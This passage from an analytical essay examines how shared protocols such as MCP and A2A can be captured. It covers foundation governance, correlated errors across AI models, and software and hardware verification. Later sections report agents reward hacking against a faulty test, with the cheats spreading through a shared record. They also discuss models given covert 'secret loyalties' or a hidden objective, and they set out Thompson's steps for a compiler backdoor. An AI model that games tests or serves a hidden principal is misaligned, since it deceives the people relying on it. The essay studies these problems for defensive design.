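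Licence changes by several companies provide evidence in favour of forking. In *Freeriding and Rebellion* (2026), Dawn Foster and Matt Germonprez studied three cases in which a company restricted the licence of an open-source program and members forked it in response. They found that companies justified these changes by accusing others of freeriding, much as Mullenweg did.

Two of the three companies later restored an open licence. According to *OpenSourceShit Part 4*, a personal blog post, Elastic did so in 2024, three years after Amazon forked its search program, and Redis followed in 2025, about a year after the fork of its database. The post reports that by then 83% of large companies that used Redis were testing or running the fork. Elastic's founder said its relationship with Amazon had recovered, so the fork may not have been the only reason Elastic changed its licence back, but a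 fork with a rich backer still seems to be a serious threat.

A fork's success depends on whether the people leaving can copy or replace the asset that gave the other side control. Hive's founders could copy the list of token balances, which was public, and edit it. Libera.Chat needed a new domain name, which is cheap. Copying Android doesn't give anyone a copy of Google's app store, and for years Google used contracts to penalize manufacturers that tried to sell an independent version of Android. FAIR built a replacement for WordPress.org's update service, but the companies that would have gained from it declined to fund it.

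The right to fork is therefore too weak to be the only protection. It would be stronger for the berth register than for Android, because each of the seven lines already holds the whole record and can pay its share of a new register. Six of them could run a copy the next day if the port recognised it.

### Captures that leave no record

These five cases are well known and often cited in writing about capture because something went badly wrong in public. They can show that a particular asset is enough to give one party control, but not how often such a party abuses that control. Many of the accounts also come from participants, including Freenode's departing staff, both sides' lawyers in the WordPress case and members of FAIR.

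Selection can also make exit look less useful than it is. Suppose there are 100 protocols, and that leaving is easy in 80 of them and hard in 20. Operators know this, so they attempt a capture in only 5% of the easy cases but in half of the hard ones. Users escape from 80% of the attempts where leaving is easy and 10% where it is hard. These numbers are invented, but they show how the history would look:

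| | Leaving is easy | Leaving is hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Attempted captures | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Users escape | about 3 | 1 | about 4 |
| Attempts that easy exit deterred | 36 | 0 | 36 |

A historian who found 14 attempts at capture, with users escaping from only about four, would conclude that exit rarely works. The historian would not count the 36 other attempts that operators would have made if leaving had been hard everywhere.

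The record can also miss captures, because an operator that quietly raises its fees or favours its own business may never provoke a revolt. Google's contracts with phone makers were in force for years before the Commission ruled on them, and most people who bought the phones did not know about the contracts.

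## Who controls the protocols that AI agents use now

The two leading protocols for AI agents, released by Anthropic in November 2024 and Google in April 2025, are too new to have a history of capture, but their published rules and software give a good idea of who could capture them.

### Agent to tool, agent to agent

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, built the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect agents to tools, which are functions an agent can call, for example to search a database or send an email. Before MCP, each pair of agent and tool might need its own connection, so ten agents and a hundred tools could need 1,000 connections. With MCP, each agent and each tool has to support the shared format only once, for a total of 110 implementations.

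*AgentBound* (2025), a paper on securing agents, describes three kinds of software that take part:

- A server offers the tools. It can run on the user's own computer or somewhere else.
- A client manages the connection to a server.
- A host is the application around the clients, such as Claude's desktop app. It enforces the rules on what the user has consented to, and it passes requests to the AI model.

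Suppose a shipping line asks its agent for a berth on Tuesday. The host connects to the port's server and gets a list of tools, perhaps one that finds free berths and one that reserves them. The host gives this list to the model, which picks a tool. The client sends the request to the port, and the host passes the answer back to the model. Neither the port nor the model can bypass the host.

Google built Agent2Agent (A2A) to let AI agents work with each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and send that agent tasks. IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A in August 2025. The first stable version, released in March 2026, added signed cards, which let an agent check who issued a card. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A. Huawei,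 for example, uses it to connect its phone assistant, Celia, to agents inside apps.

Anthropic and Google have both donated their protocols. Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation first. On December 9, 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported.

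In *Who Keeps It Open?*, Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, gives a reason for such donations. Block had published its agent program, goose, under an open licence but kept the trademarks and control of its future development. Surtani writes that people "wouldn't bet their businesses on infra one vendor controlled", and warns that anyone who captures the infrastructure can charge everyone else to use it.

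### Nine seats on the board

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) examines the foundation's charters and governance documents as of October 2026. The foundation's board controls the budget and reviews proposals for new projects. Each platinum member appoints one director, and the charter allows at most eight platinum members. The same eight companies have held those places since the launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stack reported that each paid $350,000. All the gold members share a ninth seat, and silver members have none. A separate technical committee has one seat for each platinum member and none for the other tiers.

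Two other funds within the Linux Foundation, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation, spread their board seats more widely. The first oversees Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and the second oversees PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models.

| Members | Agentic AI Foundation | Cloud Native Computing Foundation | PyTorch Foundation |
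|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | One seat each, at most eight members | One seat each, no cap | One seat each, no cap |
| Gold | One seat for all | One seat per five members, up to three | One seat per three members |
| Silver | None | One seat per ten members, up to three | One seat per ten members, up to three |
| Others | None | Chairs of two advisory and technical bodies, two elected developers | One associate member, one person from the technical council |

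The difference has grown as the foundation has added members. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) listed 49 members at its launch, 18 of them gold. By August 2026 it had 247, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 new gold members in February, and its May announcement listed four more. Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo joined as gold members in August. If none of the earlier gold members has left, at least 43 now share one seat, whereas the PyTorch Foundation's rule would give them 14.

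The founders also have a three-year veto. Any platinum member that has contributed a project can block changes to the charter, new policies, a higher cap on platinum members, or new projects. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this power, and they found no similar veto in comparable funds. Unlike the veto, the cap on platinum members has no end date.

Block (2025) described the foundation as a place "where no single company dominates". That fairly describes the board, where Anthropic has one of nine seats. But the eight platinum members together hold eight of those seats, so the arrangement protects them from one another much better than it protects outsiders. SWIFT's founders protected themselves from Citibank in a similar way.

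### Two maintainers for life

The board doesn't write the MCP specification. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) said the project's own governance model "will remain unchanged" after the donation.

Under MCP's governance model, two lead maintainers hold ultimate authority over the protocol for life. Open-source developers call this kind of leader a "benevolent dictator for life". Six core maintainers under them make the final technical decisions. Anyone can contribute and work their way up to ordinary maintainer, but the project keeps the core group small so that the design stays coherent. Bucknall and colleagues found that the lead and core maintainers all worked for platinum members of the foundation.

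Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to MCP's governance, and the community has no procedure for removing them. One lead maintainer also chairs the foundation's technical committee, a core maintainer is its co-chair, and another core maintainer sits on both the committee and the board. Some of MCP's leaders therefore sit on the bodies that might restrain them.

Other projects have strong technical leadership without this. Kubernetes contributors elect a seven-member steering committee to two-year terms. PyTorch's lead maintainer is also a "benevolent dictator", but can be removed by a large enough majority of the core maintainers.

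Bucknall and colleagues point out that the lead maintainers could use these powers to favour their employer's models, block features that would help a competitor, or refuse a security measure that their employer disliked. They don't accuse anyone of having done so. They also doubt that a fork could succeed, because MCP is so widely used and the companies that might pay for a fork already support MCP through the foundation.

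That argument is convincing for a small developer but less so for the other platinum members. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft make some of the most popular applications that use MCP. If a new version favoured Anthropic, the three companies could together keep using the old one, and most people who run servers would have good reason to keep supporting it. The lead maintainers have to take a threat to do this seriously, though they could ignore the same threat from a start-up.

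### How the IETF chooses its leaders

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no members or paid seats. Anyone can join a working group. Its chair decides when the group has reached "rough consensus", sometimes after asking people to hum for or against a proposal.

Each year the IETF draws ten contributors at random from a pool of volunteers to form a nominating committee. One way to qualify for the draw is to attend three of the last five meetings. The committee fills senior posts in the bodies that approve standards, set long-term technical direction and run the organisation's finances. Most of these posts have two-year terms. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition, the IETF draws another committee, which can remove a leader by a three-quarters majority.

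A company can still gain influence at the IETF by paying engineers to take part. Many important proposals have come from employees of a few companies. Bucknall and colleagues cite research finding that the most influential 10% of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of draft documents from 2010 to 2019. Critics also say that the IETF's confrontational style discourages non-profit organisations.

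These figures show that IETF work is unevenly distributed, but they measure who writes proposals, not who approves them. An engineer who writes many drafts still has to satisfy a working group and leaders whom other people chose. The committee is also hard to pack, because its voting members are drawn at random and IETF rules let no more than two of the ten come from the same employer.

Defenders of MCP's arrangement can point to OSI, a set of protocols that international standards bodies developed in the 1980s through national delegations. The need to reconcile everyone's interests made OSI so complicated that engineers struggled to build systems that worked together. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were discussing their work by email over the Internet protocols that OSI was supposed to replace.

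A new protocol probably benefits from a small group that can decide quickly, but the IETF beat OSI without leaders for life. The need for speed could justify giving MCP's founders special authority for a few years, but it doesn't explain why that authority has no end date or why nobody can take it away.

### Why early choices last

Opening up a protocol's governance may come too late to revise some decisions. Once thousands of people have built software around a design, even a fair and competent committee will find it hard to change.

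HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, originally had no encryption. Netscape developed an encryption layer in the 1990s, and the IETF published the encrypted version, HTTPS, in 2000. Yet in 2017, half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default. Certificates cost money, even experts found them difficult to install, and website owners who did nothing suffered little of the harm themselves.

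HTTPS became widespread after the non-profit service Let's Encrypt offered free, automatic certificates, browsers began warning people about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on federal websites. Other upgrades have spread more slowly. DNSSEC, a system that protects the directory of website names against forgery, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%.

In March 2025, MCP's maintainers added an optional way for servers to control who could use them. It relied on a procedure that lets a client register with a server the first time they connect. Many server developers didn't know how to build this safely. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study that tested remote servers with access controls and found a flaw in the registration procedure on 96.6% of them. Some flaws let an attacker intercept the codes that grant access.

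The maintainers chose a different method in November 2025. They kept the old one as a fallback despite its weak design, because removing it after only eight months would already have broken existing connections.

In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported another weakness. MCP's official software can start a server on the user's own computer by passing a command from a settings file straight to the operating system, so an attacker who can change the settings can run any program. One proposed fix was for clients to start only servers with a verified description, but this would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its developer published one. Anthropic replied that MCP is designed on the assumption that the settings are trustworthy, and that the host application's developer must protect them.

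Bucknall and colleagues don't claim to have shown that MCP as a whole has fallen behind on security. They also accept that a small leadership might impose security improvements more easily. So far this advantage looks limited, because even though the maintainers can change the specification overnight, other people run the thousands of servers that would need updating. MCP has the slow upgrades that Marlinspike expected of federated protocols, even with a few people in control of the specification.

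Browser makers sped up the move to HTTPS because they controlled what users saw by default. Companies that make MCP hosts have comparable power. If the largest few refused to connect to servers that used the old registration procedure, many developers would probably fix theirs within weeks. But these companies could also use that power to force changes that have nothing to do with security.

### What the download counts measure

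In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute looked at which tools people were getting for their agents. Stein collected 73,338 possible MCP servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and the directory Smithery, then removed duplicates, servers that no one had bookmarked, and entries that weren't working servers or didn't list their tools. This left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools. An AI model did much of the checking and sorting, and people tested samples of its classifications.

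Stein could match 3,854 of these servers to download counts from NPM and PyPI, the main distribution sites for JavaScript and Python software. The counts cover November 2024 to February 2026.

| Site | Share of downloads, top 1% of servers | Share of downloads, top 10% of servers |
|---|---|---|
| NPM | 79.3% | 93.1% |
| PyPI | 42.9% | 74.5% |

The top 1% was 13 servers on each site. "Official" servers, which registered companies publish, offered 5% of the tools but had 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Agents were also getting more power to act, as tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads.

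Stein points out that downloads are not the same as use. A developer who installs a server on a new machine every day is counted each time, while a server that runs continuously may be counted only once. The data also leave out servers accessed over the Internet and connections built into chat applications. Stein's figures therefore describe developers' experiments better than the everyday use of agents.

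Users of a popular server don't always depend on its publisher. Anyone can run their own copy of Microsoft's popular Playwright server, which lets an agent control a web browser, and those copies would keep working if Microsoft stopped publishing it. GitHub's server, however, is useless to anyone GitHub denies access.

O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice* (2025) covered 2,874 servers and found that the ten most popular had 45.7% of all the GitHub stars. Stars are a rough measure, since people use them as bookmarks. Only three of the ten relied on a single online service that users couldn't run themselves. Users therefore do depend on a few services, but the download figures alone would exaggerate how much.

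Users who run a server locally are still exposed to whoever publishes its updates. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark behaved normally for 15 versions before a later one secretly sent copies of users' emails to an outsider. MCP's official registry, a public list of servers, has put off scanning the servers' code until a future version of the registry.

### The companies that run the agents

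The Social Science Research Council's essay *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* argues that companies could control how people use MCP through the applications and data centres where agents run, even without controlling its specification. Google gained power over Android in a similar way, through its own apps and services.

A company could capture an open protocol by putting improvements into its own product and leaving them out of the protocol. Shortly before donating MCP, Anthropic gave its own developer software better ways to find and use tools. OpenAI released a kit for putting other companies' apps inside ChatGPT. The kit worked with MCP servers, but it needed new client features that OpenAI hadn't documented well, so rivals would have struggled to copy them. Researchers from both companies and an open-source project later proposed an official MCP extension for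 such apps, so this split may not last. The essay acknowledges that companies have a good record of sharing such features so far.

Hosting could be harder to share. Developers used to run agents on their own machines. The agents called an AI model over the Internet and used tools the developer had chosen. In March 2025 OpenAI began offering a service that runs the whole agent on OpenAI's servers. Google has launched a similar service, and Anthropic can also run tools and manage an agent's working information on its own servers.

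OpenAI's own web search and file search can run close to the agent, while a request to an outside tool has to cross the Internet and come back. If this adds a fifth of a second per call, an agent that makes 50 calls would take ten seconds longer with outside tools, even though MCP treats all tools alike. A developer who chooses OpenAI's tools for their speed then has more to rebuild when moving to another company's model.

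The essay suggests letting developers run their own MCP servers on the provider's machines, next to the agent. This should be possible because MCP servers can run almost anywhere and providers already run code that agents write. It would remove most of the extra delay without forcing OpenAI to slow down its own tools.

The essay doesn't measure the delays or show that developers are abandoning outside tools because of them. Its account of how lock-in could happen is plausible, but it is still a prediction.

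Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, is less worried about one company's version of a protocol becoming the default. He told TechCrunch that Kubernetes had won its market because "dominance emerges from merit and not vendor control". But the owner of a product that wins on merit can still exploit its users later. Kubernetes also favours his argument because its contributors can vote out the people who run it, which ChatGPT's users can't do.

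A tool's merit is also hard to separate from its ownership when the tool is faster because its owner runs the data centre. If outside tools could run in the same data centre and developers still preferred OpenAI's, Zemlin's explanation would be much more convincing.

### Open messages and privileged operators

MCP would probably survive if Anthropic disappeared. Its specification and software are public, several large competitors use it, and its rules provide for replacing a lead maintainer who leaves. Protection against a hostile builder is weaker and varies across the system.

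| Part of the system | Who controls it | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| MCP specification | Two lead maintainers | Ignore a new version or fork; realistic mainly for large companies |
| Foundation's budget and projects | Mostly eight platinum members | Gold members have one vote; silver members have none |
| A local tool server | Whoever publishes its updates | Keep an old copy or switch to another server |
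| An online service behind a server | The service's owner | Use a competitor, if there is one |
| The application that runs the agent | Its maker, often an AI company | Switch, but rebuild some connections and tools |

No company is privileged in every row, and a small developer can still write a server without anyone's permission. That improves on a closed system in which one company approves every tool. But the foundation's ownership of the specification has little effect on the last three rows. Even with A2A donated, for instance, Huawei still runs Celia and can influence which app gets a user's request.

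The seven shipping lines would have the same problem if they used A2A to trade berths. The builder could run a mediator and publish a signed agent card for it. The other lines' delegates could check the signature, but this would only prove that the mediator belonged to the builder. They could then send their offers in a format that no single company owns. The builder would still see all seven private limits and choose which deal to propose. Removing that privilege would take several instances of the mediator and a quorum, which A2A doesn't supply.

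A2A could make it easier to leave a bad mediator, though. If a competing mediator also used A2A, the lines could connect their existing delegates to it with much less new software. A line would still be at a disadvantage if it switched before the others did.

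## Experiments on whether AI instances are independent and can be audited

A quorum of five out of seven mediators would protect the shipping lines from a dishonest builder only if no more than two mediators went wrong at once. Researchers have measured how often separately written programs and separately trained models fail together, and have tested how well outsiders can discover what a model's maker trained it to do.

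### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the classic experiment on programs. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a small anti-missile program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

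Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those tests.

Many of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so recruiting programmers from different places did little to prevent shared mistakes.

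Voting still helped a lot. A single program failed on about 700 tests in a million on average. The published failure counts imply that, among three randomly chosen programs, at least two would fail together on about 37 tests in a million. That figure would have been about one if the failures had been independent. A vote among three programs was therefore roughly 19 times as reliable as a single program, rather than the several hundred times expected from independent failures.

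Supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The study was limited, since its programs had at most about 1,000 lines and all solved one problem, and most of the students had little work experience. A larger experiment might find more independence or less, but Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that no experiment could justify assuming independence in programs that must almost never fail, because joint failures would be too rare to count.

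Cost used to be the main objection to writing several versions of the same program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that interest in the practice has revived because language models write code cheaply. The shipping lines could now afford four versions of the register's software. But if one AI model wrote all four, they might share mistakes, as the students' programs did.

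### Different companies' models make the same mistakes

Researchers have since run similar comparisons on language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards on which many models had answered the same multiple-choice questions. It counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) counted errors in a similar way for legal questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

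| Study | Models | Measure | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Helm leaderboard | 71 | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% by chance |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 13% by chance |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | At least 15 | Same wrong answer among failing models | 87% | – |
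| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | Correlation of forecasting errors | 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 among people |

The comparisons with chance exaggerate the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even strangers would often choose the same one. A mistake in the answer key would also make models that answered correctly appear to share an error. The human forecasters are a better comparison, although their figure comes from earlier research on other questions.

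Using models from different companies reduces shared errors only modestly. On the Helm leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the difference was about 7 points. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any link between them. A federation that judged independence by company name would have treated these two models as independent.

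Better models also tend to be more alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers used a measure that corrects for this:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

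Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A score of zero means the models agree no more often than that, and higher scores mean their mistakes are more alike. On both sets of questions the researchers used, the scores rose with the models' accuracy.

The forecasting result gives a feel for what seven opinions are worth. Suppose seven forecasts are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have correlation r. Averaging them leaves this share of a single forecast's squared error (setting aside any bias they all have):

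(1 + 6r) / 7

With r at 0.2, which is typical of people, the average has 31% of the error of one forecast. With r at 0.77 it has 80%, so the seven models are equivalent to about 1.25 independent ones.

A majority vote can do worse than the best voter. On questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Part of the shortfall presumably came from weaker models in the group. But at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. That favours having each line's model propose deals and a published formula choose among them, with votes used only for questions that no rule can settle.

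The models also should not judge one another's proposals. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a more accurate model from Meta right 67% of the time. If four lines ran models from the builder's favourite family, the builder's proposals would have an advantage without anyone cheating.

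Shared mistakes can also lead every decision-maker to reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Similarly, if a small shipping company's unusual paperwork confused one AI instance, it might confuse most of the others.

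None of these studies tested deliberate bias. If one company secretly trained its model to favour the builder, there would be no particular reason to expect the same bias in other companies' models. Using models from several companies therefore protects much better against a planted bias than against a forged port notice that misleads every model that reads it.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

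Instances can also affect one another while they run, because each reads what the others have written. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions were to report an impossible task and not to tailor code to the tests. Agents cheated by writing code that returned the faulty test's expected answer.

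Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. It cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. Agents that saw only honest work cheated 4% of the time, while those that saw a cheat marked as accepted cheated 94% of the time.

Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In another, adding a line saying an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

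Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and nothing was marked as accepted or rejected. One planted agent always cheated. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

Warnings worked well if they came early. In teams of six with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

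The lines could apply this by giving every instance a chance to object before a deal enters the shared record. They could also keep votes secret until all seven are in. Each instance would first publish a fingerprint of its vote and reveal the vote later, so that it couldn't copy the others or change its vote.

Restarting instances between disputes might also help. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

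Models differed greatly in Vaid's tests. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This suggests that a federation using several models could limit a cheat that would spread through seven copies of the same model. But no developer's models can be relied on to resist copying cheats, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied them far more often than an OpenAI model did.

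Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. An AI mediator handling a contract dispute may behave differently.

### Different operators or different models?

Adding operators protects against different failures than adding models does. Seven companies running the same model can stop any two of them from altering the record, but they can't correct a flaw in the model by voting, because all seven share it.

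| Threat | Seven operators, one model | Seven operators, several models |
|---|---|---|
| An operator tries to alter the record | Strong protection | Strong protection |
| A model's maker plants a bias | None | Strong, if no maker supplies more than two instances |
| A question is hard for most models | Almost none | Some |
| A false document misleads the models | Almost none | Some |
| Instances copy a cheat from the record | Little | Depends on the models |

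If the operators of all seven instances rent the same closed model, its maker is privileged even if it runs no instance and has no vote. The maker can withdraw the model or change it overnight, and may be able to read the private limits that the lines send to the model. The operators can't overrule the maker, because its model influences every vote they cast.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Its maker can't withdraw or alter copies that the lines already have. But a bias that the maker planted before release would still be in every copy, so open weights don't make seven copies independent.

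Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lag behind the most capable models by an average of three months. The gap may be larger on unfamiliar tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

A few months hardly matter for reading a berth contract, but the cost of running a very large model might matter. Tunguz gives 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights) for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which is too much for seven AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. If each line rented 16 such chips, to leave room for the model's working memory, at an illustrative $4 an hour per chip, it would pay about $560,000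 a year, and all seven lines together would pay about $3.9 million.

A shipping line could afford that, but most of the public libraries that Stanger hopes will run instances couldn't. They could run a smaller model. One with 32 billion parameters fits on a single chip, which would cost about $35,000 a year at the same price per chip.

### Checking the software

The lines also need a way to check that each instance runs what its operator claims. Reading the source code alone isn't enough, because computers run a version translated by a program called a compiler, and a compiler can be built to add instructions that appear nowhere in the source.

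Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the problem in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker would work in three steps:

1. Change the compiler's source so that whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself, it inserts both changes again.
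3. Translate the compiler once, then delete both changes from its source.

The source of the compiler and of the login program now looks clean, but every new version of the compiler passes the attack on.

David A. Wheeler developed a defence called diverse double-compiling and described it fully in a 2009 dissertation. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler, which the checker uses to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final result should match it bit for bit, because compilers that behave the same way produced both from the same source. Any difference needs an explanation. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a major C compiler, and also used it to detect a deliberate attack in a small compiler.

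The second compiler can have other flaws as long as it is free of the same attack, so the check again depends on the two compilers not failing in the same way.

Reproducible builds extend this kind of check to ordinary software. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Developers have to remove small differences, such as the build date or the order in which the computer lists files. Early examples include Bitcoin's main program and the Tor Browser.

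Each shipping line could then build a new release itself and publish the file's fingerprint. The lines would install the release only if five fingerprints matched, so the builder couldn't substitute a program that differed from its source. The lines would still have to read the source. In 2024 somebody hid a backdoor in the official releases of XZ, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, after spending about two years gaining the maintainer's trust. Anyone who built the program from those release files would have reproduced the backdoor. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it because logins had become about half a second slower.

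AI models are much harder to check in this way. Repeating a large model's training would be very expensive and would probably produce a slightly different file. The lines can compare fingerprints to confirm that two instances use the same weights, but this doesn't show what the model learned.

### Checking the machine

A line that has checked the published software still can't see what runs on another line's computer. Attestation addresses this with a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running. A chip in the computer contains a secret key that only the chip should be able to use, and the chip's maker vouches for that key. As the computer starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of each program before running it. An outsider sends a new random number, which stops the operator from reusing an old answer, and the chip signs the number together with the fingerprints.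 The outsider then checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the published software.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records the fingerprint of every production release of the server software in a transparency log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. An iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers running a logged release can read it. The request also passes through another company's relay, which hides the user's Internet address from Apple and makes it harder to steer one person's requests to a compromised server.

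This makes secret changes much riskier for Apple and limits what a rogue employee could do. But Apple also designs the chips, vouches for their keys and writes the iPhone software that checks the signatures, so users still have to trust Apple not to build a chip that signs false reports about the software it is running.

The shipping lines would be better off using chips from a company that doesn't trade berths. The builder could run a mediator on such a chip, and the other six could check that it was running the agreed program. They would then have to trust the chip maker instead of a rival. The chip maker has less reason to cheat them, but a government could pressure it. Researchers have also broken some attestation systems, and because few companies make suitable chips, a single flaw might affect most of the instances.

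Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is fair. If the agreed software contains a biased model, the chip will correctly confirm that the biased model is running.

### Checking the computation

Another way to catch an operator that has secretly changed its model is to rerun its inputs on the original model and compare the answers. Two instances with the same weights and input should give the same answer when the model's deliberate randomness is switched off, but in practice they often don't.

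A model can answer the same prompt differently because of rounding. A computer that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total, and that difference may change the next word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traced much of the variation to servers processing several requests together, because the order of the additions depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time. In one test, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers. With the order of the additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a separate batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

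If AI mediators gave repeatable answers, they could use the kind of agreement protocol Castro and Liskov designed, which requires every instance to get the same result from the same input. Instances can repeat one another's work only if they run the same model, but they need different models to avoid failing together. The lines could compromise by using four models and running no more than two instances of each. Most instances would then have a partner that could check their work, and no more than two votes would come from the same model.

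Checking every answer would double the computation, so the lines might check a random sample. If partners repeat 5% of the work, they have a 99.4% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 100 answers, but only a 5% chance of catching one that falsifies a single valuable answer. The lines should therefore check every high-value dispute and sample the rest. The partner also has to see the input, including any private limits in it, unless the check runs on attested hardware that hides the data from the hardware's operator.

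Cryptographic proofs avoid this problem. The operator publishes a fingerprint of its model and supplies a short proof with each answer that this model produced it. Outsiders can check the proof without seeing the model's weights, and some versions can also hide the input. A company with a closed model could use such proofs to show that it hadn't quietly changed the model.

The obstacle is the time needed to compute a proof. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) presented a system that took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. An ordinary pass takes about a second or less on similar hardware, so the proof took roughly a thousand times as long. At that speed, it would be practical for the lines to prove that a short published formula had chosen the winning deal, but not that a large model had read every document.

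### Secret loyalties

Even a perfect proof shows only which model gave an answer. That model could still have what Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), call "secret loyalties", meaning that someone trained it to serve one person or group covertly while it appears to work normally for everyone. They are mainly concerned that a leader could use such systems to seize power. They add that a secretly loyal system might pass its loyalty on if it helped build its successors.

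A dishonest builder could use a smaller version of this. The builder's model might treat all seven shipping lines fairly, except when a rival urgently needed a berth, when it would propose a slightly worse deal for that rival. The source code, attestation and proof would all still pass inspection.

Several research groups have planted hidden behaviour in models and asked auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in AI training would reward. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

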